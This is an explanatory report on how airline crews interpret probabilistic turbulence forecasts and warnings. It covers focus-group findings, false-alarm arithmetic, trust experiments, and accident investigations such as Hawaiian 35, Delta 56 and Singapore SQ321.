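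Pilots also have to read the chart correctly. *Interpretability of Aviation Weather Information Displays for General Aviation* (Blickensderfer, Guinn and colleagues, 2020) found that private pilots misinterpreted most of the weather products tested, and named poor design and lack of training as possible reasons. *The Effects of Display Type, Weather Type, and Pilot Experience* (2021) compared computer-generated maps such as GTG with charts on which a forecaster outlines the hazardous area. The 204 pilots' scores varied with the type of chart, the type of weather and their experience. Even the most qualified group had a median of 260 flight hours. Airline pilots have far more experience and training, so their error rates should be lower, but they read the same legends and colour scales.

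### Reading a percentage

GTG is a deterministic forecast, which gives one expected value for each place and time. A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of each outcome, so it contains more information but is harder to read. The fullest account of how people in aviation read probabilistic turbulence forecasts is the FAA's *Probabilistic Turbulence Forecast Research Results* (2020), a set of slides about focus groups the agency ran from August to November 2019.

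The 40 participants were 12 private pilots, 12 airline dispatchers, 12 meteorologists, three airline pilots and one helicopter ambulance pilot. With only three airline pilots, the results can show what kinds of answer airline pilots give but not how common each answer is. The researchers showed the groups five mock-up displays. Two put a deterministic map and a probabilistic map side by side, two showed a single map, and one hid everything below a percentage the user chose. Some versions used white, green, yellow and red for probability, and others used blues and purples.

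The researchers asked whether "a 20% chance of moderate turbulence over a region" means that the whole region has moderate turbulence 20% of the time or that 20% of the region has moderate turbulence. Among the airline pilots, dispatchers and meteorologists in the summary table, 13 chose the whole region, 10 chose part of it and two gave no answer. The three airline pilots split one to two. Seven of the 12 private pilots did not answer because they were unsure how to interpret the forecast.

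Both readings are defensible. Knecht (2019), in *Exploring General Aviation Pilots' Response to Graphical Presentation of Probabilistic Weather*, gives the definition that US forecasters use for the familiar chance of rain:

P = C × A

C is the forecaster's confidence that rain will fall somewhere in the area, and A is the share of the area that will get it. The same calculation works for turbulence. If forecasters are 20% confident of turbulence across the whole region, P is 0.2 × 1, or 20%. If they are certain of turbulence across a fifth of the region, P is 1 × 0.2, which is also 20%.

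The risk at a randomly chosen point is the same in both cases, but the risk to a crew crossing the region differs. In the first case, the crew has a one-in-five chance of a rough ride all the way across. In the second, if the rough air lies in scattered patches, the crew will probably meet some of it, but only for part of the crossing. The percentage alone doesn't show which case applies, so the participants who disagreed were making different assumptions about something the forecast left out.

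The percentage filter in the mock-ups used agreement between models. If three of 15 models show moderate turbulence at some point, the agreement is 20%. That equals a 20% chance only if moderate turbulence has occurred on about a fifth of similar past occasions. The airline pilots and dispatchers said users could learn to understand a properly defined probability, but not a measure of model agreement.

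The researchers also asked how probable turbulence would have to be for participants to change a route. All three airline pilots said they would fly through light turbulence whatever its probability. The answers for stronger turbulence were as follows.

| Group | Moderate turbulence | Severe turbulence |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots (3) | Depends on the stage of flight; one would go around as needed | Any probability |
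| Dispatchers (12) | Above 50% | Any probability would start a discussion |
| Airline meteorologists (4) | 40–60% | Any probability for some, 40% for another |
| Meteorologists at air traffic control centres (4) | 40–80% | Lower than for moderate |
| Private pilots (12) | About 50% | About 30% |

Most people wanted more certainty before acting on moderate turbulence than on severe turbulence. Half of the dispatchers said their answer would depend on how long the aircraft would be in the turbulence.

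The airline pilots' rule of avoiding severe turbulence at any probability can't be meant literally. A forecast built from many models may show a tiny chance of severe turbulence over a very large area, and a crew that avoided every area with a 1% chance would have few routes left. The pilots probably meant a probability large enough to stand out on a map. All of these answers also describe only what people said they would do while looking at mock-ups on the ground, with no fuel, schedule or controller to consider. The answers don't establish that 50% is the right threshold for acting, because that depends on the drawbacks of the detour and the harm from a possible injury.

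### Colours, words and the severity behind the number

Participants disagreed about which colours should show probability. Pilots already read green, yellow and red as increasing severity, so they may take an area coloured red for high probability to mean severe turbulence. Most private pilots and most government meteorologists wanted separate colours for probability. The airline pilots leaned towards shades of a single colour. One of them suggested orange, and another preferred hatching over the existing severity colours.

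The groups agreed more about words and numbers. Nearly everyone preferred a percentage to a decimal or to a count such as 5 out of 15. According to the summary, most groups also favoured "low, medium and high" for probability and "light, moderate and severe" for severity. A hurried reader could easily confuse a medium chance of moderate turbulence with a moderate chance of something else, a drawback the slides do not discuss. The groups also did not settle what percentage "low" or "medium" would stand for. One airline pilot said pilots would need to learn what the words mean during training.

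The airline pilots wanted to see probability and severity together, with the option to view them separately. They need both because a 90% chance of light turbulence would not change their route, while a 10% chance of severe turbulence would. They also wanted a separate probability for each severity, so that a 40% chance of moderate turbulence would not hide a 100% chance of light turbulence. They also asked to be able to enter their flight's route and select the aircraft type, which would deal with much of the threshold problem.

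The pilots were less positive about probability by itself. The three airline pilots rated, on a five-point scale, the statement that a probabilistic display would provide better information than a deterministic one. Their average score was 3.67, and the median was 3, the neutral score. The FAA researchers attributed this to how heavily pilots rely on severity.

The interviews and the questionnaire ratings conflict on whether pilots need to be able to switch the data sets behind a forecast on and off. In the interviews, all three airline pilots said they did not want to do this and thought it was a job for meteorologists. On the questionnaire, the same number of airline pilots were asked whether this ability was necessary, and their agreement averaged 4.67 out of 5. Two of them must have agreed strongly and the third agreed.

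The questionnaire's wording probably caused this. Pilots could take switching "each forecast (data set)" to mean switching between the deterministic and probabilistic maps, which the airline pilots did want. Their interview answers are a better guide because they gave reasons, and in the interviews they did not want to choose among weather models in the cockpit.

The slides contain other inconsistencies, where the summary does not match the detailed answers at the back. In the summary, two of five dispatchers had heard of EDR, but in the detailed answers eight of 12 had. Both meteorologists from local forecast offices knew the term in the summary, but neither did in the detailed answers. The summary also has all the dispatchers using GTG every day, while in the detailed answers 10 of 12 used it and only about half did so regularly.

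The summary records no answer from most private pilots on the meaning of 20%, but in the details most chose the whole-region reading. The summary also reports that private pilots who fly only by eye found probabilistic forecasts difficult, while in the details a majority of private pilots found turbulence forecasts easy to interpret. Not every group answered every question, which might explain the different totals for dispatchers but not the two meteorologists. For the airline pilots, the main difference is that in the details one of the three asked for a clearer definition of 20%, while the summary lists all three as choosing a reading.

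A larger sample would help more than a closer reading of these slides. Horne's *Finding a smooth ride* describes a survey in which the same FAA programme asks private pilots, airline pilots and dispatchers for their views on turbulence tools.

### Adding up the risk along a route

A pilot who understands the percentage at one place still has to combine it with the percentages at all the other places the aircraft will cross. Suppose a route has five segments, each with a 20% chance of moderate turbulence. If the segments are independent, each has an 80% chance of being free of it, and the chance of meeting it at least once is:

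1 − 0.8⁵ = 1 − 0.33 = 0.67

If a route crosses five segments that each have an independent 20% chance of turbulence, the crew has a 67% chance of an encounter, although no part of the map shows more than 20%. If all five segments instead lie in one layer of air that will either become turbulent along its whole length or stay smooth, they are fully dependent, and the chance for the route is 20%.

A map can show the same 20% chance of turbulence in every segment of a route whether the crew's chance of meeting turbulence along the route is 20% or 100%. Suppose forecasters run 20 versions of the forecast, and four show turbulence in each segment. If the same four show it in every segment, the crew's chance of meeting turbulence is 20%. If a different four show it in each segment, and together these groups include all 20 versions, the chance is 100%. The second case can happen when forecasters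 are sure that a patch of turbulence exists but not where it will be.

A pilot cannot work out the risk for a whole route from a map of separate percentages alone, because the map doesn't show which versions of the forecast had turbulence in which places. Combining the percentages as if they were independent can be badly misleading. If each segment has a 20% chance of turbulence, dividing the same route into ten segments instead of five raises the calculated risk from 67% to 89%, though the air has not changed. Software that has all 20 versions can avoid this problem by counting how many show turbulence anywhere on the route.

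The probability shown for a storm also depends on how far away it is. Forecasters know less about where a storm will be in an hour than in ten minutes, so a probabilistic map spreads the more distant risk over a wider area, with a lower peak. Knecht illustrates this with a bell-shaped hill of probability whose peak is proportional to 1/σ², where σ measures the uncertainty in the storm's position. If σ falls from 1.2 to 0.9 as the aircraft approaches, the peak rises by a factor of (1.2/0.9)², or 1.78. A pilot who accepted a yellow area at long range could therefore find it red on arrival, even though the storm had behaved as forecast.

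One pilot in Knecht's experiment described how an area that had looked weak turned orange and then red, which forced a late change of course.

### Trials of displays that show uncertainty

Building such displays is partly a meteorological problem, but in *Weather Uncertainty in All Phases of Aviation Decisions*, FAA officials Abelman and Pokodner (2016) thought it even harder to learn how people understand and apply uncertainty. The experiments so far concern storms and small aircraft, which researchers have studied more than turbulence.

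Knecht asked 18 private pilots to steer around simulated storms using three displays. One showed only past radar images, one added a deterministic forecast, and one added a probabilistic forecast. When the pilots rated how much they liked each display on a seven-point scale, the averages were 3.5 for past radar alone, 5.4 with the deterministic forecast and 6.3 with the probabilistic one. They also expected either forecast to keep them safer than past radar alone. With so few pilots, the differences between the two forecasts could be due to chance.

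Preference is weak evidence of safety. The study doesn't show whether the display pilots liked best helped them stay clear of storms, because the sponsors told Knecht not to measure how close they came. Pilots took longer with the forecasts, about 82 seconds per scenario compared with 60 for past radar. Part of the difference came from longer image loops, but a crew seven minutes from rough air would notice the extra time.

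The pilots' comments suggest that some of them misread the probabilistic map. It used one set of colours for the strength of past rain and another for the probability of future storms. One pilot said it was easy to confuse the probability colours with radar echoes, and another warned that pilots expect darker colours to mean a stronger storm. When Knecht asked what information the display gave, only two of 17 pilots mentioned that it was based on agreement among many forecasts. The question was open-ended, so others may have known this without writing it down.

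Knecht also asked what risk of meeting heavy weather the pilots would accept. Their answers averaged 22% but varied widely. The number is hard to interpret because the instructions defined risk as the chance at a given place and time. Accepting 22% at each of five independent points would mean accepting a 71% chance over the whole route, and few of the pilots probably intended that.

A probabilistic map may also change pilots' behaviour simply because it marks a larger area. If five forecasts put a storm in slightly different places, a map that combines them marks all those places and covers more area than any single forecast. Knecht cites an earlier FAA-sponsored study which suggested that pilots may react more strongly to probabilistic maps for this reason. A pilot who keeps farther from a storm when using such a map has not necessarily weighed the probabilities.

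*Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)* (Parmar, 2020) describes an experiment by Beringer and Ball in which pilots with high-resolution radar images were more likely to continue into bad weather, because they believed they could fly around or between the storms. Turbulence maps with finer grids could likewise encourage pilots to fly through narrow gaps, even though those gaps may be smaller than the forecast error.

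Parmar tested an aid, called FRREED, that did the arithmetic for pilots. It gave a single probability for the whole route that the aircraft would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. Some participants judged the safety of routes from radar images alone, while others also had the aid at one of three levels of accuracy. The lowest level matched current weather forecasting, the middle was about the best that forecasters could reach in the near future, and the highest was probably unattainable.

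Participants with the aid made better decisions than those with radar alone. As the aid became more accurate, their decisions improved further and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. This is the most encouraging result for showing uncertainty in the cockpit, and it came from a display that combined the information for users instead of leaving them to combine it by eye.

Pilots need to know where along the route turbulence is likely, as well as its overall probability. A 60% chance of moderate turbulence somewhere in the next 45 minutes may help them choose between two routes, but it is not enough for deciding when to stop the meal service.

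## When crews believe a warning and when they discount it

Pilots who understand a warning still have to decide how far to believe it, and they judge that partly by how earlier warnings turned out. Because moderate turbulence is rare, even a good detector can give more false warnings than correct ones.

### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

A warning followed by turbulence is a hit, and a warning followed by smooth air is a false alarm. Turbulence that arrives without a warning is a miss. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of warnings that are hits:

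PPV = (p × H) / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the base rate, the share of route segments that have turbulence. H is the share of rough segments that get a warning, and F is the share of smooth segments that get one.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 route segments have moderate or worse turbulence, and a system catches 80 of them. If it also warns about 10% of the 9,900 smooth segments, it produces 990 false alarms, and only 80 of its 1,070 warnings, about 7%, are correct. If it still catches the same 80 but warns about only 1% of the smooth segments, it produces 99 false alarms, and 80 of its 179 warnings, about 45%, are correct.

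How common turbulence is can affect the share of correct warnings as much as the software does. On a winter day over mountains, perhaps 10% of segments are rough. Over 10,000 such segments, the system with the 10% false-alarm rate would produce 800 hits and 900 false alarms, so 47% of its warnings would be correct. A pilot who judged the system by its performance on calm summer nights would trust it too little over the Rockies in January.

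The same formula turns published detection scores into predictive values.

| Case | Base rate | Turbulence detected | Smooth air wrongly flagged | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative system | 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| Illustrative system, fewer false alarms | 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| Illustrative system, rough day | 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Extended Richardson number (Foudad and colleagues) | 0.08% | 76.2% | 20.7% | 0.3% |
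| Machine-learning model (Gökdeniz and Ülkü), as tested | 50% | 80.9% | 15% | 84% |
| The same model at a 1% base rate | 1% | 80.9% | 15% | 5% |

Gökdeniz and Ülkü tested their model on equal numbers of rough and smooth reports, so most of its warnings were right. Smooth air is much more common in ordinary flying, so most warnings there would be false alarms even with the same detection scores.

Crews would find a larger share of warnings correct than the 0.3% reported for the extended Richardson number. Foudad and colleagues chose the cutoff that best separated rough air from smooth, which is looser than a cutoff for sending alerts would be. They also scored individual aircraft reports, each covering a short stretch of air, whereas a crew will probably count a warning about a whole region as correct if any part of the crossing is rough.

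The term "false-alarm rate" is easy to misread. In the example, it means the share of smooth segments that get a warning. Meteorologists also use a "false alarm ratio", which is the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong. A supplier's claim of "10% false alarms" could therefore mean that 90% of warnings are correct or, at a 1% base rate, that only 7% are.

A warning that is right 7% of the time is still informative. In the first example, 20 of the 8,930 segments without a warning are rough, or about 0.2%, so turbulence is about 33 times as likely after a warning as without one. A captain could reasonably switch on the seat belt sign for a 7% chance of moderate turbulence but refuse to burn fuel on a detour. Someone who saw only the refusal might conclude that the captain did not believe the system.

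Designers can reduce misses by lowering the warning threshold, but this increases false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold raises detection from 80% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%. Misses fall from 20 to 10, false alarms rise from 990 to 1,980, and the share of warnings that are correct (the PPV) drops to about 4%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends partly on how the extra 990 false alarms affect the crew's response to the next warning.

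### What false alarms and misses do to trust

Joachim Meyer argued in 2001 and 2004 that people's compliance with a warning system when it warns is distinct from their reliance on it when it is silent. In theory, compliance should depend only on the PPV, and reliance only on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences in which nothing is wrong. False alarms should therefore erode compliance, and misses should erode reliance.

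Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge for system failures, which occurred in half of the trials. One group had no aid. The other groups heard spoken alerts from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

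| Aid | Alerts that were correct | Silences that were correct | Average time to respond to a real failure when an aid sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds (same kind of trial, no alert) |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 seconds |

Missed failures did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed most failures still responded at once when it sounded, because they knew its alerts were always right. False alarms slowed students so much, apparently because they checked the gauge before responding, that they did worse than students with no aid. Checking had some value, since they went along with only 35% of the false alarms.

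Reliance fit the theory less neatly. False alarms made students with the false-alarm-prone aid keep checking the gauge when the aid was silent, even though nothing was ever wrong during those silences and they could have concentrated on the joystick. Their average tracking error before any alert was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid and between 98 and 131 for students with a perfect aid or none. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance, but the false-alarm group clearly tracked worse than the group with the perfect aid. They still agreed with a correct silence 92% of the time, nearly the same as the 93% with the perfect aid.

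Dixon and colleagues offered several possible reasons. False alarms interrupt people more often than misses and are easier to notice, so people may come to see the whole system as unreliable. They may also look at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert. This fits an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, in which participants flying simulated drones with a false-alarm-prone aid spent more time looking at the underlying gauges and less on their other tasks.

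One objection was that each imperfect aid made only one kind of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, gave 60 students aids that produced both false alarms and misses. After a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", the students searched a blurred grid of digits for a 3. The researchers varied either the share of red cues that were correct (positive predictive value, or PPV) or the share of green cues that were correct (negative predictive value, or NPV) between 75% and 95%, and held the other at 90%. They measured how much each cue changed a student's willingness to report a target, compared with having no cue.

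Compliance was about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But students relied on green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, and gave them no weight when red cues were right only 75% of the time, although 90% of the green cues were then correct. Students would have scored better in every condition by simply following the cues.

Noticeability alone can't explain this result, because both cues were visible and the researchers told students after every trial whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that people fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so they stop relying on the absence of a warning as soon as anything lowers their trust.

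The two experiments had only about eight and 15 students per condition, but both found that false alarms can reduce compliance as well as reliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance. Compliance and reliance are therefore worth measuring separately, but a designer can't assume that false alarms affect only compliance.

The sizes of these effects are much harder to apply to turbulence. Targets or failures occurred in half of the trials, and even the worst aid's alerts were right 56% of the time. In the illustrative turbulence system, 7% of alerts are right, and a pilot gets about 50 false alarms for every miss. Crews also respond differently than the students did when there is no alert. A pilot who keeps scanning the sky when the tablet shows a clear route has less attention for other work but may catch a storm that the forecast missed.

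### The "cry wolf" effect in working aviation

In the "cry wolf" effect, false alarms lead people to ignore real ones or respond to them late. In a laboratory study, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that student pilots complied less with alerts about nearby aircraft as the share of false alerts rose. The best evidence from daily operations concerns air traffic controllers, whose software alerts them when two aircraft may pass too close.

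*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts and classed 47% of the alerts as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true ones or respond later, which suggests they had not learned to ignore alerts. Aircraft also did not come too close more often at those facilities. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

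That last finding probably explains much of the result. Controllers watch both aircraft on a display, so they can see a conflict developing and check an alert within seconds. A pilot warned of clear-air turbulence can't see it outside or on radar. The controllers' alerts were right about half the time, much like those of the false-alarm-prone aid in the laboratory. The study is good evidence that skilled people can tolerate many false alerts when they can check them, but it doesn't show how they respond to alerts they can't check.

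Wickens and colleagues mention contrary evidence in the journal version of the study, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. They note that some aircraft collisions had been partly attributed to the cry wolf effect, and that research in health care and system monitoring had found that false alarms cause it. An accident can show that someone ignored a true alert, but whether they did so because of earlier false alerts is usually a matter of interpretation.

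Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US centres handling cruising traffic were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have been counted as a nuisance. The estimate therefore can't be used to test for a cry wolf effect.

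*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in West African upper airspace and classed 313 as false. That is a PPV of 0.6%, far lower than in the US study. The researchers warn that controllers might come to disregard other alarms with the same sound, but they did not measure whether this happens.

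Pilots can also distrust a warning system because they understand its limits. Early ground proximity warning systems measured the aircraft's height above the terrain directly below, so they could not detect a mountain ahead. *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kept pilots from fully trusting the system until manufacturers added a forward-looking version in the 1990s.

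Miller and colleagues also surveyed 220 pilots, three-quarters of them airline captains or first officers, about artificial intelligence in general. About 52% trusted it to assist with pilot tasks, 19% did not, and the rest were neutral. Asked separately, 73% believed it could make accurate and timely decisions. These answers are weak evidence about turbulence warnings, because a pilot who likes the technology may still discount an app that has been wrong all month, and one who dislikes it may still have everyone seated when the map shows severe turbulence.

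### Why pilots get poor feedback

Pilots seldom learn whether a warning was right, unlike the students in the alarm experiments, who found out after every trial whether the aid had been right. A smooth ride after a warning may mean that the warning was false, that the turbulence moved or that the crew avoided it.

This can make a system seem worse than it is, even to a pilot who keeps careful count. Suppose a pilot gets 100 warnings, 45 of them correct. Fifty are strong warnings supported by other evidence, and 35 of those are correct. The other 50 are weak, and 10 of those are correct. The pilot flies around all the strong ones and through all the weak ones.

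The pilot then has 10 rough rides after 100 warnings and may conclude that the system is right 10% of the time. A more careful pilot, who counts only the warnings flown through, gets 10 out of 50, or 20%. The true figure is 45%. The pilot acted sensibly, but avoiding the most credible warnings removed the best evidence in the system's favour.

How much a crew learns about a warning's accuracy depends on how it responds. If the captain seats the cabin and stays on course, the ride is a fair test of the warning, at least for that path and moment. If the crew changes altitude or route, it can learn whether the warning was right only from another aircraft. Sometimes a flight that stayed at the original altitude reports bumps over the radio. An individual pilot has too few flights to check the warnings systematically, but an airline could compare them with automated EDR reports from every aircraft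 that flew through the areas they covered.

Misses give crews much clearer feedback than false alarms do, because everyone on board feels turbulence that arrives without a warning. Dixon and colleagues thought false alarms were more noticeable than misses in the laboratory, but the reverse may be true of turbulence. A pilot can attribute a smooth ride after a warning to luck or good avoidance, but it is harder to explain away a flight attendant's injury when the map showed no turbulence. However, misses are far rarer than false alarms. No experiment has tested which of these matters more to airline pilots, so the laboratory difference between them may not hold for turbulence.

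Pilots may learn to discount warnings even when the warnings are correct. Most moderate turbulence injures nobody, so a crew that continues cabin service after a warning will usually experience only a few bumps, even though the warning was right and the decision was risky.

### Crews who had a warning and continued

On December 18, 2022, Hawaiian Airlines Flight 35, an Airbus A330 from Phoenix to Honolulu, flew into severe turbulence at 40,000 feet that seriously injured four people and caused minor injuries to 20 others. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, published in December 2024, attributes the accident to the crew's decision to fly over a storm cell they had seen instead of around it, despite sufficient weather information.

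The crew of Flight 35 was warned three times before the encounter. Before departure, a dispatcher told the captain about possible turbulence and storms hidden within other clouds. In flight, another dispatcher sent a SIGMET for such storms with tops at 38,000 feet, which the crew acknowledged. Seven minutes before the encounter, a controller warned of "moderate to extreme precipitation and turbulence" over the next 40 miles. About half a minute later, the controller told another Hawaiian Airlines crew about light chop, moderate turbulence and cloud tops at 41,000 feet, above Flight 35's altitude. The Flight 35 crew may have overheard this.

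The crew also had evidence that the ride would be tolerable. Another of the airline's flights had reported smooth air at 40,000 feet, and the captain described smooth flight under a clear sky, above a cloud layer. When a plume of cloud rose in front of the aircraft, the captain adjusted the weather radar and both pilots saw "nothing" on it. The radar is less sensitive at high altitude and does not detect small droplets, so an empty screen was weak evidence that the cloud was harmless.

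On the cockpit recording, a crew member predicted that the aircraft would "clear most of it". The turbulence began 36 seconds later. About two and a half minutes after that, the crew said they should have "gone around it".

The warnings the crew is known to have received came from forecasters, who issued the SIGMET, and from dispatchers and controllers. None was an algorithmic turbulence warning. A satellite image from seven minutes before the encounter showed a greater than 50% probability of moderate or worse turbulence at the site, but the NTSB does not say that the crew had it. The accident is therefore evidence of how a crew weighed official advisories against its own view, and only an analogy for how a crew might treat an alert on a tablet.

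Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look stronger than they did at the time. Of 21 pilot reports within 120 miles over six hours, only the accident crew's described severe turbulence, and seven described light to moderate turbulence. A crew that believed all the other reports would still have expected moderate turbulence at worst. Hawaiian Airlines, in a statement carried by ABC17 News, called the turbulence "stronger than anticipated and reported".

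One way to guard against hindsight is to judge the decision by rules and facts that the crew had beforehand. The remark about going around, which the NTSB treats as a sign that there had been time to do so, is weak evidence because people say such things after any bad outcome. The airline's manual is much stronger evidence. Under its guidance, crews were not to fly over a storm cell whose top was at or above 25,000 feet, or to clear the top of any cell by less than 5,000 feet. At 40,000 feet, the aircraft was only 2,000 to 3,000 feet above the cloud layer before the plume rose, so the decision would have broken that guidance even if the ride had been smooth.

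### A crew whose tablet showed green

Delta Flight 56 comes closer to a test of reliance on an algorithmic product. On July 30, 2025, the Airbus A330 was climbing out of Salt Lake City for Amsterdam when it met some turbulence over the mountains, as the crew had expected. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2025), the crew noted at 35,000 feet that the turbulence predicted on their tablet's weather application was "in the green", and they saw only light, high cloud. The captain turned off the seat belt sign at about that time.

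As they climbed to 37,000 feet, the pilots saw storm clouds building and asked to turn right. The controller suggested a left turn instead. The pilots had heard no bad ride reports, and when they checked the horizon and the radar, the only worrying echoes were 40 to 50 miles away, so they accepted. After the turn, an updraft carried the aircraft to 38,000 feet, and it then rose and fell repeatedly for about two and a half minutes. Seven of the ten cabin crew were injured, two seriously, and 18 passengers went to hospital for assessment.

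The published facts don't establish that the application missed the turbulence or that the crew relied on it too much. The crew read the green display before the final climb and before the controller's turn took them off their intended path, so the display may have been right for the air it covered. The captain may have turned off the sign because of the display, the smoother ride, the thin cloud or all of them. The NTSB does not name the application or say what kinds of turbulence it predicted.

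A convective SIGMET, the US advisory for dangerous thunderstorms, was in force for the area and warned of cloud tops above 45,000 feet. The green display and the SIGMET could both have been correct, since a SIGMET covers a wide area and much of the air inside it may be smooth. The preliminary report does not describe how the crew weighed the two.

As of early December 2026, the NTSB had not published a final report or a probable cause. KSL's *20 passengers sue Delta over '2.5 minutes of terror' from turbulence* reported that twenty passengers sued Delta in June 2026, but the lawsuit is not evidence of what the crew should have believed.

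### Crews with no usable warning

Some crews have no warning to discount. The NTSB found that no SIGMET, AIRMET or pilot report of significant turbulence was in effect when an Endeavor Air flight met turbulence that reportedly seriously injured one passenger.

On May 21, 2024, Singapore Airlines Flight SQ321, a Boeing 777, hit severe turbulence at 37,000 feet over Myanmar. One passenger died and 56 people were seriously injured. According to the South China Morning Post's *Final report reveals truth behind deadly Singapore Airlines flight SQ321 turbulence*, several analysts soon blamed clear-air turbulence. But the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau of Singapore's *B777-300ER, 9V-SWM Turbulence Event over Myanmar* (2026) concluded that a fast-growing storm cloud was the likely cause. Its top rose from about 27,500 to 40,000 feet in ten minutes.

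The pilots said they saw no cloud on their path and that the radar display was empty. The forecast map in their briefing showed storm clouds from the south of Myanmar onward but no clear-air turbulence over the country. The violent drop came nineteen seconds after the first shaking. The captain switched on the seat belt sign before the drop but had no time to make an announcement.

The empty display was probably misleading. Ground radar and satellite images showed rain and widespread cloud in the region, and four other crews steered around storms using a different model of radar. Crews had reported weak or missing echoes from the accident aircraft's radar three times in the preceding month, most recently six days before the accident. The manufacturer tested the equipment and found no evidence that it had failed to show the weather, but the investigators could not rule out that it had failed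 without giving a fault message. They also could not explain why the pilots saw none of the widespread cloud.

Pilots have good reason to trust their radar in normal flying. On about 29,000 of the airline's Boeing 777 flights, crews reported weak or missing echoes 32 times, about once every 900 flights. The true rate may be higher, because crews can report missing echoes only after noticing weather that the display should have shown. A pilot who sees an empty sky and an empty display has no sign that the equipment needs checking.

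An investigator could easily misread the crew's request for a shortcut as a sign that they knew of a storm ahead. Less than five minutes before the turbulence, the pilots asked a controller for a more direct route "due to weather". After the accident, they told investigators that the weather did not worry them and that they had mentioned it to improve their chances of getting the route. The recording supports their account, since it contains no discussion of weather between the pilots before the encounter.

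The crew had no algorithmic turbulence warning either. After the accident, Singapore Airlines switched on the EDR display in its pilots' weather application, added a layer that forecasts rapidly growing clouds, and introduced the SkyPath turbulence application. It is uncertain how much the EDR display would have helped, because the four other aircraft met only light to moderate turbulence and none had flown through the air where the accident happened. The forecast of rapidly growing clouds addresses the hazard more directly, but the investigators did not test whether it would have warned this crew in time.

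## When the tablet, the radar and other pilots disagree

On Flight SQ321, the pilots' radar display was empty while ground radar and satellites showed rain and widespread cloud. A crew with that ground radar and satellite data on a tablet would have had to decide which display to believe. Airline crews often face milder versions of this choice, because their sources observe different things at different times and can disagree even when they are all working properly.

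### What each source can and cannot show

An aircraft's own radar shows the rain ahead with almost no delay, but it may not show all of it. Heavy rain absorbs and scatters the beam (attenuation), so the area behind a line of storms can look clear when it isn't. In a survey of US pilots that NCAR ran for the FAA in 2022, more than 40 described such limits. Lindholm reports in *Industry Perspective of Weather Technology in the Cockpit (WTIC) Program* that some put the range of their radar as low as 80 nautical miles, which an airliner at 480 knots covers in ten minutes. The display also covers only a sector ahead of the aircraft, so a crew planning a wide detour may turn towards weather it can't yet see.

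A tablet can show images from ground radars, which in the United States come from a network called NEXRAD. The images cover the whole storm area, including what lies behind the first line of storms, and most pilots with a connection rated them their most valuable weather product. But one pilot said the images were delayed by 10 to 20 minutes, and Lindholm gives a delay of at least 15 minutes for some of them.

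Suppose the picture is 15 minutes old and a storm is moving east at 40 knots. The storm is already 10 nautical miles east of where the map shows it. If the aircraft needs another seven and a half minutes to get there, the storm will move 5 more. A route that clears the storm's eastern edge by 12 nautical miles on the map would pass through the storm.

A pilot who knows a storm's speed can correct an old radar picture for the storm's movement but not for its growth. The cloud that probably caused the SQ321 accident rose rapidly within ten minutes, so a 15-minute-old picture could date from before the rise began. Many ground radar pictures also lack cloud height, so a storm that the flight would easily clear looks the same as one that rises far above the aircraft.

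The tablet also needs an Internet connection. Over 40 of the surveyed pilots called their cockpit Wi-Fi unreliable, and those who flew internationally said they had no Internet for part of the flight. Without a connection, crews rely on radio and text messages. One pilot on a flight to Ecuador received a SIGMET as a list of about 20 boundary points, spent some 20 minutes plotting them, and found that the area did not touch the route.

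Controllers also work from a delayed weather picture. One pilot described a controller advising a right turn to avoid storms, when the crew could see on the aircraft's radar and through the window that the storms had already blown clear. The crew stayed on course and had a smooth ride.

| Source | What it shows best | What it can miss | Typical age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's own radar | Rain ahead | Clear-air turbulence; weather behind heavy rain or out of range | Seconds |
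| Ground radar on the tablet | The whole storm area | Recent movement and growth; often cloud height | 10–20 minutes |
| Turbulence nowcast | Expected intensity by place and altitude | Fast-growing storms; thin layers | Mixed, from minutes to hours |
| Automated EDR reports | Measured turbulence along one flight path | Air that no equipped aircraft has crossed | Minutes or more |
| Other crews on the radio | The ride at one altitude, with details on request | Altitudes nobody has tried | Minutes |
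| View from the window | The shape and growth of clouds | Clear-air turbulence; storms hidden by cloud or darkness | None |

### The 2022 pilot survey

NCAR put its questionnaire online on May 19, 2022. An earlier presentation with the same title (Lindholm, 2022) gave June 30 as the due date for the final report, so pilots had at most six weeks to answer. NCAR reached them through four pilots' unions and the US association for business aviation. Over 200 pilots responded. Most flew for US airlines on domestic routes, and 90% flew scheduled passenger flights.

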